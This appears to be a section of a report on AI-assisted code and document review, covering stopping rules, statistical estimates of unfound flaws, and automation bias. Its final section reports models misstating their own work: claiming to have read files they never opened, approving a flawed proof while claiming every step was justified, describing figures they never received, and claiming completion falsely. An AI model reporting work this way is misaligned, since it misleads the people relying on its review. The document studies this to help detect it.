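With n at 0.5 and C at $110, the fifth pass is worthwhile if H, the average cost of an escaped flaw, is more than $220. If flaws in this program usually cost $150 each to fix later, the team should stop. If they could send customers the wrong bill and cost $2,000 each, the expected benefit of the pass is $1,000 and the team should continue. The estimate of H should be based on the flaws found in recent passes, because late findings are often less serious than early ones.

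The forecast is rough. If chance alone determines which flaws turn up in a pass, finding one new flaw is compatible with a true average of anywhere from almost zero to 5.6 new flaws per pass. Finding none is compatible with an average of up to three, so one such pass is weak grounds for stopping when a missed flaw would do serious damage.

**The count can also fall because the passes are too similar.** Dong decided in advance to call a curve flat if the last pass added less than one percentage point of detection. GPT-5.6 Terra's eighth pass still added 1.9 points. Claude Haiku 4.5's curve did flatten, but Dong had run the model at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. Its verdict varied on only three of the 110 faulty functions, so later passes had little chance of adding anything, however many flaws remained.

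Before stopping, a team should therefore try at least one pass with a different focus or a different model. The Linux developers tested their reviewer on an old version of the code with a known security hole, where a function failed to check the user's permission. The reviewer missed it after two general requests for a review, but found it after a third request that asked for security problems. A curve drawn from general reviews alone could have flattened before the reviewer found the hole. Working out how many flaws remain after the curve flattens requires a separate statistical estimate.

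The report should include the reason for stopping, the number of passes and what each pass added. In the billing example, a budget of $300 would have run out after the second pass. The team's list of 17 confirmed flaws would have looked thorough, even though the reviewer had found five of them in that last pass. The report should then read "stopped because the budget ran out; the last pass found five new flaws." After the fourth pass, it could read "stopped because another pass would cost more than it was expected to save; the last pass found one new flaw."

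## Estimating how many flaws remain unfound

Four passes over the billing program found 20 confirmed flaws, but the program might have contained 21 or 50. Three common methods can estimate the total. Seeding uses the share of planted flaws that the reviewer finds. Capture–recapture uses the overlap between reviewers. Discovery-curve methods use the number of flaws that turn up only once in repeated passes. Someone has to confirm the findings first, because false alarms distort all three estimates.

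### Seeding

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Mills with proposing in 1972 that artificial defects be planted in a program before testing it. Planted flaws can also be used to score a reviewer in a general test, but to estimate how many flaws remain in a particular artifact, the team plants them in a copy of that artifact.

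Suppose a team plants 20 flaws in a contract. The reviewer finds 16 of them, along with 12 natural flaws. If it finds natural flaws at the same rate as planted ones, then:

Total natural flaws = natural flaws found / share of seeded flaws found = 12 / 0.80 = 15

Three natural flaws would therefore remain, but 20 seeded flaws is a small sample. The exact binomial method, which is a little more cautious than the Wilson formula, gives a range of about 56% to 94% for the true detection rate. Dividing the 12 natural flaws found by each of these rates gives a total of roughly 13 to 21, so about one to nine remain.

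Even this range is too narrow, because luck also affects how many natural flaws the reviewer finds. If its detection rate were exactly 80%, finding 12 flaws would be compatible with any total from 12 to 20. Allowing for uncertainty in the detection rate as well widens the range to between 12 and 25.

A bigger problem is the assumption that seeded and natural flaws are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and colleagues that seeding is inaccurate because planted defects are much easier to find. Mahmud's chip test also suggests that they are easier to find. If the contract reviewer catches 80% of seeded flaws but only 50% of natural ones, the 12 natural flaws it found imply a total of 24, so 12 remain instead of three. Unusually subtle seeded flaws would make the estimate too high.

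The mix of seeded flaws also affects the estimate. Paina and colleagues found that wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the bugs agents reported but 9.9% of the bugs maintainers fixed. Missing cases for supported inputs made up 7.7% of the agents' reports and 18.0% of the fixes. A team that seeds mostly calculation errors could therefore overestimate how well its reviewer finds the bugs its developers care about.

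Estimating each type of flaw separately reduces this problem. Suppose a program has ten seeded calculation errors and ten seeded missing cases, and the reviewer finds all of the calculation errors but only six of the missing cases. It also finds 12 natural flaws, of which three are calculation errors and nine are missing cases. The estimated totals are 3 / 1.0 = 3 calculation errors and 9 / 0.6 = 15 missing cases, or 18 natural flaws altogether. Pooling the two types would give an estimate of only 12 / 0.8 = 15.

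Seeding is also the only one of the three methods that is informative when the reviewer finds no natural flaws. Suppose the reviewer finds 16 of the 20 seeded flaws and no natural ones. The formula estimates that the contract has zero natural flaws, but the true detection rate could be as low as 56%. At that rate, the reviewer would miss all of three natural flaws about 9% of the time and all of four about 4% of the time, so the contract could plausibly still contain up to three.

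### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate how many deer live in a forest by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching a second group. If most of the second group are marked, the population is probably small. In 1973, Basin applied this method to software by treating the defects that one tester found as marked and checking how many of them a second tester also found.

Suppose one reviewer finds 24 confirmed flaws and another finds 20, with 16 in common. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's flaws. If its 20 findings are also two thirds of all the flaws, the total is 30. Chapman's version of this estimate makes a small correction, which also keeps the result finite when the reviewers have no findings in common. Let a and b be the number of flaws each reviewer found and m the number both found.

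Estimated total = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (25 × 21) / 17 − 1 = 29.9

The reviewers found 28 different flaws between them (24 + 20 − 16), so about two of the estimated 30 remain unfound. The estimate has a standard error of 1.8, so the true total could be about 33 through chance alone, which would leave five unfound.

Suppose the artifact also contains 20 flaws that neither reviewer can detect, perhaps because they depend on a document that neither has seen. The true total is 50, but a, b and m are the same as before, so the estimate is still 30. The team would believe it had found 93% of the flaws when it had found only 56%.

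The estimate can be badly wrong even if every flaw has some chance of being found. Suppose an artifact has 20 easy flaws, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 22 flaws, 17 of which the other also finds, so together they find 27 different flaws. Chapman's formula estimates a total of 28, which implies that only about one flaw remains, but 13 do, nearly all of them hard.

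Estimating easy and hard flaws separately would give the right answer in this example, 20 of each. Briand and colleagues describe a simulation by Vander Wiel and Votta in which grouping defects this way improved the estimates. But a team has to decide which flaws are hard without relying only on how many reviewers found them. It would also have little data, because two reviewers would have fewer than one hard flaw in common on average.

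### How well it worked in software inspections

Eick and colleagues were the first to use capture–recapture in software inspections, where several people read a document separately before meeting to discuss it. They didn't know how many defects their design documents had, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using data from two experiments in which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center reviewed requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. Six to eight people had read each document, so the researchers could form every possible team of two to six and compare each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

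The estimates were generally too low. With two or three inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a typical error below 20% and no extreme outliers. The jackknife, the best method for three inspectors, typically underestimated the total by 27%. Some other methods were less biased but occasionally produced enormous overestimates. Going from two inspectors to four improved the estimates a great deal, and adding more helped less.

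Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife because it allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of different flaws found and adds most of those that only one reviewer found:

Estimated total = different flaws found + flaws found by one reviewer × (k − 1) / k

Here k is the number of reviewers. If four reviewers find 28 different flaws, eight of them found by only one reviewer each, the estimate is 28 + 8 × 3/4 = 34. The researchers also tried using the methods' average error in earlier inspections to correct them, but found that this had theoretical limits, which their data confirmed.

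Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations favored the jackknife estimator, but that there was still too little experience of using capture-recapture in practice.

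The evidence from human inspectors therefore supports using at least four reviewers and expecting the estimate to be too low. Models trained on much of the same text may be less independent than the NASA inspectors, who worked separately.

### Counting the flaws found only once

If repeated passes keep finding the same flaws, there is probably little left that the reviewer can find. If many flaws turn up in only one pass, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. This comparison works only if the team keeps the duplicates from each pass and leaves the flaws unrepaired until the last pass is done.

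Suppose the four passes over the billing program produced these results:

| Passes that found the flaw | Number of flaws | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Total | 20 | 53 |

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next confirmed report describes a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws found exactly once by the total number of confirmed reports. Here that is 4 / 53, or about 7.5%. Each pass produces about 13 confirmed reports, so a fifth pass should add about one new flaw. The shrinking number of discoveries suggested half a flaw, but both forecasts are rough.

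Anne Chao's estimator gives the number of flaws not yet found. Let f₁ be the number found once and f₂ the number found twice.

Flaws not yet found = f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 16 / 10 = 1.6

The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If every flaw has the same small chance of being found in each pass, the formula gives the expected number of flaws that no pass finds. If some flaws are harder to find than others, this number will be too low, so statisticians treat it as a lower bound.

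Böhme brought these methods to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as a search for new species. He applied them to fuzzers, programs that run software on automatically generated inputs. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), it also gives an upper bound on the chance of exposing an error when the fuzzer hasn't found any yet. This is possible because a fuzzer records other discoveries, such as new paths through the program, whereas a clean report from a model contains nothing comparable to count.

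The estimate's meaning depends on where the reports come from. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to reports from people trying out software before its release. Used this way, it estimates how likely a user is to encounter an unknown defect, which can matter more than the number of defects. In the paper's example, ten defects behind an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. If the reports come from repeated model reviews, the estimate describes only what the same reviewer would find next.

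Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but this holds only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, estimates from 25 reports averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%, but 47% of the individual estimates were too low.

Estimates of the number of unseen flaws can depend heavily on the formula. *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer* (Stone, 2026) describes a software team that had two to four models review each of 18 artifacts, mostly code. Of the 154 flaws the team confirmed, 87 were found by only one model, 43 by two, ten by three and 14 by four. Chao's formula gives an estimate of 87² / (2 × 43), or about 88, flaws that no model found. A common correction for small numbers of reviews multiplies this by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of reviews. This lowers the estimate to 44 if k is two and 66 if k is four.

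These estimates would also lower the models' detection rates. GPT-5.5 caught 59.5% of the confirmed flaws in the code it reviewed. If 44 to 88 more flaws exist and are spread evenly over the code, its true detection rate is between 38% and 46%. However, the figures combine artifacts with different numbers of reviewers, and a flaw is more likely to be found by only one model when only two looked for it.

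### When reviewers miss the same flaws

Capture–recapture works best when the flaws one reviewer catches are no more or less likely than the rest to be caught by another. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in astrophysics papers and measured how strongly six review systems were correlated in which errors they caught. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means that two systems caught the same errors only as often as their detection rates would predict, and 1 means that they caught exactly the same ones.

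The table shows how correlations of this size affect the estimated total for an artifact with 100 flaws and two reviewers with the same detection rate. If that rate is p and the correlation is r, the estimated total is on average about 100 / (1 + r(1 − p)/p).

| Correlation | Estimated to remain, 60% detection | Really remain, 60% detection | Estimated to remain, 30% detection | Really remain, 30% detection |
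|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 49 | 49 |
| 0.04 | 14 | 17 | 41 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 53 |
| 0.54 | 3 | 29 | 5 | 60 |

The more often reviewers miss the same flaws, the lower the estimate of remaining flaws becomes, even though more flaws actually remain. The error is larger for weak reviewers because they miss more flaws in common.

The paper benchmark can be used to check capture–recapture because its total number of errors is known. Of the 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, Skepthical caught 70.6% and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 61.0%, with a correlation of 0.27 between their catches. These figures imply that together they caught about 146 different errors and missed about 31. Capture–recapture would estimate a total of about 155, which would leave only about nine unfound.

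The same two systems had a correlation of only about 0.04 on the 45 citation errors, so the method's estimate of the total would be close, at 42. One likely reason for the low correlation is that only Skepthical looked up the cited papers. Their correlation was also about 0.04 on numerical errors. Two reviewers that both used the long prompt, one a pool of three models and the other Claude Code, had a correlation of 0.48. Using a different method or different evidence may therefore make reviewers more independent than adding another model with the same instructions.

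Other recent studies also find that models miss the same flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on known security flaws and gave each model four attempts. Every model found 21 of the flaws, and no model found 11 others, nine of which were in C programs. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, none of the five models found anything in 19 of 150 code samples. The overlap between models' findings can't reveal flaws that every model misses, because those flaws don't appear in the counts.

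Models from different companies are somewhat more independent than repeated runs of one model. In Song's experiment with planted errors, two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of the errors that either one caught, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so the two best models may not be the most independent pair. Much of that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where models can agree on a wrong answer, and it may not carry over exactly to missed flaws.

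The size of the correlation depends heavily on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three model families on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, higher than for any pair in the paper benchmark. A team therefore can't use a correlation measured on another kind of work to correct its own estimate.

**A human reviewer may be more independent, but the estimate can then be too high.** *PRISM* (2026) describes a paper on which four human reviewers together raised 14 valid flaws and a model-based reviewer also raised 14, with almost no overlap. The people concentrated on the experiments, while the model often questioned how widely the results applied. If the two sets had no flaws in common, Chapman's formula would estimate 224 flaws in total. A single match would cut that to about 112. Neither number is useful, because the people and the model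 were mostly looking for different kinds of flaws.

Human reviewers who use models may also be less independent than they appear. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper have come to overlap more in content, even between reviews that a detector did not flag as AI-written. A team that wants an independent human check should therefore keep the model's findings from the reviewer until the review is finished, and ask the reviewer not to consult a model.

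### Why repeated runs of one model say little about what remains

Repeated runs are an easy way to get data for these formulas, but the results can be misleading because every run comes from a reviewer with the same knowledge and habits. In Paina and colleagues' audits of whole software projects, a second run of GPT-5.6 Luna repeated, on average, 57% of the findings from the first. Capture–recapture would put Luna's detection rate at 57%, but Luna caught only 7.6% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. For Muse Spark 1.3, the corresponding figures were 63% and 15.9%.

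The total estimated from two runs is also too low. A Luna run made about 2,640 different findings, so an overlap of 57% implies a total of about 4,600, but five runs produced 5,689 different findings and ten produced 7,472. Replacing the second run with the maintainers' fixes would raise the estimate more than sevenfold, to about 35,000, because agents and maintainers tend to find different bugs.

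Paina and colleagues tested whether the ten Luna runs fit a simple model in which every finding has the same chance of appearing in each run. Under that model, only about 105 findings would be left to discover after the tenth run, but the data clearly ruled it out. The best-fitting model had a core of recurring findings and an endless supply of rare ones. A program can't contain endless bugs, so if the findings really never ran out, a growing share of the new ones would have to be false. The total number of unconfirmed findings may therefore keep rising long after the reviewer has found every real flaw it can.

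The misses were much more stable than the rare findings. Other models found a known bug only 5% of the time when none of nine Luna runs had found it, compared with 87% when all nine had. Repeated runs therefore mostly show how much chance affects whether a model finds the flaws it is able to find. They reveal little about the flaws it can't find, and another model may not find those either.

Sometimes a different model finds many more flaws. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched 12 parts of Windows for security bugs. Grok found 18 bugs in the first million tokens of output per search, six in the next million and one in the million after that. OpenAI's Sol found 116 in the same software. A team using only Grok would probably have concluded that few bugs were left beyond the 25 it had found.

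### When to report an estimate

When the reviewers are similar and the flaws are confirmed, a team should treat capture–recapture and Chao estimates as lower bounds. These estimates are too low when reviewers share blind spots or some flaws are harder to find than others, although chance can still push a single estimate too high. In the example with 28 flaws found and 30 estimated, at least two more probably remain. With fewer than four reviewers, even the lower bound is rough.

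These estimates are no longer lower bounds if the reviewers specialize in different kinds of flaw or if false alarms remain in the counts. Seeding can also be wrong in either direction, but it usually underestimates the total because planted flaws tend to be easier to find than real ones.

A team that has tested its reviewer on known flaws can use the result to check the overlap estimate. Suppose the reviewer that found 24 flaws had caught 36 of 50 known bugs in an earlier test. Its 72% detection rate implies a total of 24 / 0.72, or about 33 flaws, and the interval around that rate gives a range of 29 to 41. The overlap estimate of 30 is near the bottom of this range. If the test bugs resemble the ones in the artifact, the team should plan for the higher figures.

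In some cases, a team should give no estimate of the total:

- **Every review was clean.** With no findings from either reviewer, Chapman's formula gives exactly zero, however many flaws there are.
- **The reviewers share only one or two flaws.** One more match could halve the estimate.
- **All the passes used the same model and prompt.** The team can forecast what another pass would add, but not how many flaws remain.
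- **The reviewers lacked the evidence needed to find an important kind of flaw.** If no reviewer saw the client's requirements, their overlap can't show how many terms in the contract break them.

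## What a clean report does to the people who rely on it

When a reviewer misses a flaw, the developer or lawyer who reads the work next may still catch it. The review affects whether they do, because people tend to inspect mainly what it flagged and may put in less effort overall. Researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

Automation bias can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong finding, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. The review of the billing program listed seven of its ten flaws and one problem that did not exist. A developer who tries to fix the nonexistent problem makes an error of commission. If a developer stops looking after reading the list and so misses a flaw they would have found without it, that is an error of omission. Detecting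 errors of omission requires a comparison with people who reviewed the same material without the aid.

### Developers with and without a model's review

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review small Java or Python programs. The researchers had inserted 48 issues across 12 programs. Most concerned structure or documentation, and the rest were functional bugs.

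Some developers reviewed code without help. Others started from a review by GPT-4, which identified 42% of the inserted issues on average. A third group started from a review that identified all of them. The researchers had written this review but presented it as automatic. The developers completed 24 reviews in each condition.

| | No aid | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
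| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes spent (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in own review, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept most of what GPT-4 had reported, 89% on average, so their reviews were longer. But the additional issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the inserted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other findings an average of 1.6. The serious bugs GPT-4 missed included a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

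GPT-4's review helped developers find more low-severity issues but no more of the serious ones. Neither it nor the complete review saved time, probably because developers still had to read and verify each comment. Developers' confidence barely rose even when they went from finding half the inserted issues to finding nearly all of them. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance.

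Developers given GPT-4 reviews also commented on more of the same lines. Each developer still commented on about as many lines, but the 24 reviews together covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 when developers had no aid. If two people start from the same model's review, the second will probably add less than a second independent reader would.

The detection rates are harder to interpret. GPT-4 found roughly 42% of the inserted issues and people alone found 50%, so together they could have found from 50% to 92%, depending on how much their findings overlapped. If their detections were independent, the total would have been 71%. The actual result was at the bottom of the range. Either GPT-4 caught almost nothing that people would have missed, or people who had its review found fewer of the issues it missed than they would have alone. Tufano and colleagues favor the second explanation,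 and the narrower spread of lines supports it, but the experiment can't rule out the first.

The study was also small and used an old model, GPT-4. According to its regression, if developers alone find 50% of such issues, the true rate with GPT-4's review could be anything from 33% to 66%. Developers who had the review found as many inserted issues as those who didn't, so *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) goes too far when it describes the experiment as showing that starting from a model's review is counterproductive.

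Tufano and colleagues asked for replications, but nobody appears to have published one with a current model. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still listed automation bias among the questions that controlled studies of AI-written code should investigate. A stronger model would find more of the serious issues, but it might also give people more reason to stop looking for the ones it missed.

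### When every check passes

Only one of GPT-4's 12 reviews listed no issues, so the experiment provides little evidence about clean reports. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested their effect more directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote a function, and automatic checks then passed or failed it. Two of the functions were correct, two had a defect that the checks caught, and two had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

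Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that had passed the checks (39%). In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful attempts, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost equally confident when they succeeded. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect.

Programming skill helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of these defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

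A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to that last figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The checks in the experiment were ordinary tests, not a language model's review. Every hidden defect came with a passing result, so the experiment can't show how many more defects people would have caught without that result. It does show that people can be confident in faulty work after a clean result, even when they know the checks are limited.

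### What field studies can and can't show

*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) describes a year-long deployment in more than 1,900 repositories at the software company Atlassian. People wrote 35.6% fewer comments, and the median change got through review 30.8% faster. The model may have made comments that people would otherwise have written, or people may have looked less carefully. To tell which, Atlassian would need to know how many flaws escaped review before and after the deployment.

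Other evidence on speed and quality is less favorable. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 1.02 million changes in 207 GitHub projects that adopted AI reviewers, and found that reviews became more efficient but their quality did not improve. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites a study in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but took longer to close each change.

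People are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand changed lines in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes that used AI and to 46% for changes with no detected AI use. Since both fell, AI-written code can't be the whole explanation. Comments are also a weak measure of attention. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed a hidden defect and 43% when they didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

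Studies have produced conflicting results on how people review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' changes, their approval rate for those changes rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Their approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

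In contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people had become more likely to review agents' changes at all. More than half of agents' merged changes had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 only about 14% had none, close to the rate for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, with more changes getting reviewed but each review becoming shallower. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that some of their results reverse depending on whether the developer who asked the agent for the code counts as an independent reviewer.

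**The largest randomized experiment compared review outcomes but did not measure missed flaws.** *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, run at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Among papers whose authors allowed reviewers to use language models, the organizers randomly moved 1,686 to reviewers who could not use them and left the other 15,191 under a policy that permitted limited use. Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Scores and reviewers' confidence were also nearly identical, but reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy.

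These results don't show that a model's list of flaws is harmless. The permissive policy let reviewers use models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to identify the paper's weaknesses. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a forbidden use, so the two groups differed less than the policies suggest. Nobody had planted flaws in the papers, so the data might not show when a reviewer overlooked a serious error.

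Among the reviewers who used models, 76.3% said doing so saved time, 57.2% said it made them more confident in their evaluations, and 83.7% said they had read and verified the output very or extremely carefully. These are self-reports from people who chose to use a model, and the randomized comparison found no difference in confidence.

### What people and agents could catch together

People also miss a lot when they review unaided. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned an inserted flaw. *The End of Code Review* even argues that human review provides no genuine assurance.

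CRBugBench supports part of this argument. Claude Opus 5's top five findings included 71.9% of the bugs. Human reviewers had caught 50%, but only because Yang and colleagues chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed. Neither group includes bugs that nobody has noticed, so 50% is not the share of all bugs that human reviewers catch.

The benchmark can also show how many bugs people and agents might catch together. People caught all 500 bugs in the first group, and Opus 5 caught 321 of the 500 in the second (64.2%). Together they caught 821 of the 1,000 bugs (82.1%), including 102 that people caught and Opus 5 missed.

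This total assumes that people review code as carefully with the agent's review as they did without it. The people who found those 102 bugs had not seen Opus 5's findings, and they might have skipped some of the code containing the bugs if they had. The total also assumes that developers act on every correct finding, but they may dismiss some. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's, though many of the rejected suggestions may have been wrong or trivial.

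Let A be the agent's detection rate, B the share of bugs that only people caught, and s the share of those that people still catch after seeing the agent's review.

Combined detection rate = A + s × B

For Opus 5, A is 71.9% and B is 10.2%. For the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, A is 33.0% and B is 28.5%.

| Bugs that only people caught, and that they still catch | People with Opus 5 | People with Haiku 4.5 |
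|---|---|---|
| All | 82.1% | 61.5% |
| Half | 77.0% | 47.3% |
| None | 71.9% | 33.0% |

With Haiku 4.5, people and the agent together do worse than people working alone if people stop catching more than about 40% of the bugs that the agent misses. This can't happen with Opus 5, as long as people act on its correct findings, because the agent alone catches more than they did. Complacency therefore does the most harm with a weak reviewer, or with a strong one on work it does badly. The total could exceed 82.1% only if people used the time the agent saved to search more thoroughly elsewhere.

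### Ways to keep people looking

**Having people review first is the most direct remedy.** Tufano and colleagues recommend using a model's review only as a further check after a person has inspected the code. The model then can't influence the person's first search, and its findings can only add to theirs. A tool can enforce this order by hiding its findings until the person submits comments. This order saves no human time, and the experiment did not test it. People might also search less carefully if they know that a model will check the code afterwards.

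In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten people at the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two real changes. For one change, the assistant gave a summary and possible concerns at the start. For the other, it answered only when asked, partly so that its highlights would not distract from the rest of the code. Participants generally preferred to get the assistant's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. A person's own search may matter most for those same changes, since agents miss more bugs in large ones. The study measured preferences and did not count missed flaws.

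Another option is to show people what the reviewer examined as well as what it found. A list of unread files is useful because agents hardly ever report flaws in lines they have not read. But a list of files the agent did read could mislead people. The leading agents in CRBugBench opened the faulty file in nearly every run but did not identify the bug in about 41% of those runs. A tool that marked every opened file as "reviewed" would have marked the faulty file even in the runs where the agent missed the bug.

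A general warning may not be enough, since the participants who missed hidden defects had read that the checks were limited. *From Code Review to Code Critique* presents a tool that directs people to the parts of a file most likely to need their attention. Yang and colleagues suggest also highlighting the parts where the agent's confidence is lowest. Highlights could still draw people's attention away from the rest of the file, as GPT-4's comments seemed to do.

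A team can also give people the work that the AI reviewer does badly. In CRBugBench, people did relatively better than agents on bugs that affect maintainability (odds ratio 2.7), and relatively worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs (0.59). Yang and colleagues recommend that people stay responsible for long-term maintainability and a project's priorities, and that they carefully review large, mixed changes.

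Suppose a set of contracts contains 70 flaws in the existing text and 30 missing protections. The model reviewing them catches 90% of the flaws in the text and 20% of the missing protections, which leaves 7 and 24 undetected. If a lawyer then rereads everything and catches half of what is left, about 16 problems remain. If the lawyer spends the same time looking only for missing protections and catches 80% of those left, about 12 problems remain. The narrower search leaves fewer problems as long as the lawyer catches more than about 65% of the remaining missing protections. But nobody then checks for the seven flaws in the text, so the team needs to know how often the model misses flaws of that kind.

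*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that combines a risk score, a model's review and automated tests to decide which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer. The system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and approved more than 331,000, and Meta reports that this did not compromise production safety during the gradual rollout. This is evidence for automating review of low-risk changes, but it doesn't show what would happen with riskier ones.

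Regular feedback might also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, including any defects they had missed. Participants then fixed 51% of hidden defects, up from 28%. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain the improvement. A team could plant known flaws in ordinary work and tell people afterwards which ones they missed, but it would probably have to do this often, because the effect of visible failures is short-lived.

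A team can test any of these remedies on its own staff, using artifacts with a known flaw that its reviewer missed. It randomly assigns some people to see the artifact with the clean report and others to see the artifact alone, then compares how many in each group find the flaw. If people find 50% of such flaws alone and 30% with a clean report, the team needs about 93 reviews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can then repeat the test with the remedy in place.

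## Stating, calibrating and auditing a completeness claim

Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a spreadsheet of information that a researcher had extracted from ten documents on health and town planning. They had deliberately added 39 errors, and the model caught two. Swapped rows and columns had left 40 cells with the wrong contents, but the model reported that these cells were correct and cited page numbers in the documents as support.

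The model had also called the spreadsheet accurate before the researchers added the errors. Its assurance was much the same for good and bad data, so it was almost no evidence of accuracy. The experiment was small and used a 2024 model that had to check several documents at once. A current model would probably catch more errors, but page numbers alone would still not prove that it had compared each cell with its source.

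### Four claims in one

When a reviewer claims to have checked everything, a reader may take this to mean four things:

1. The reviewer read the whole artifact.
2. It looked for every important kind of flaw.
3. It usually finds flaws of those kinds when they are present.
4. Few or no flaws remain.

A report should address each of these separately, because one can be true when the next is false.

Claims about which files an agent read are the easiest to check, because its log records what it opened. In a file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 mathematical proofs in full after opening one. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its contents. Claude Opus 5 gave a much better account of the proofs,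 listing the 74 it had read line by line and calling 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you." It missed one of the three planted errors, but its readers knew that it had not read most of the proofs.

Even a true claim to have opened every file can mislead. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines. Agents also misreported what they had read. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof, some runs restated the flawed step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none. In Alharbi's test of paper reviewers, half of the reviews that models wrote from text alone described figures the models had not received.

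Admissions of incomplete work seem more reliable than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with records of their work. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. In Yang and colleagues' study of 435 work reports, about a third of the false or unsupported claims overstated how complete the work was.

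Software should therefore write the first part of the claim from the log. Smyth and colleagues ignored any line that appeared in more than one file, then checked which of the remaining lines had reached the model through its tools. This gives the number of files opened and the share of lines read. For a claim that cites a page, the reviewer can supply the exact words it relied on, and a program can confirm that they are on that page. A person or a second check must still determine whether the words support the claim.

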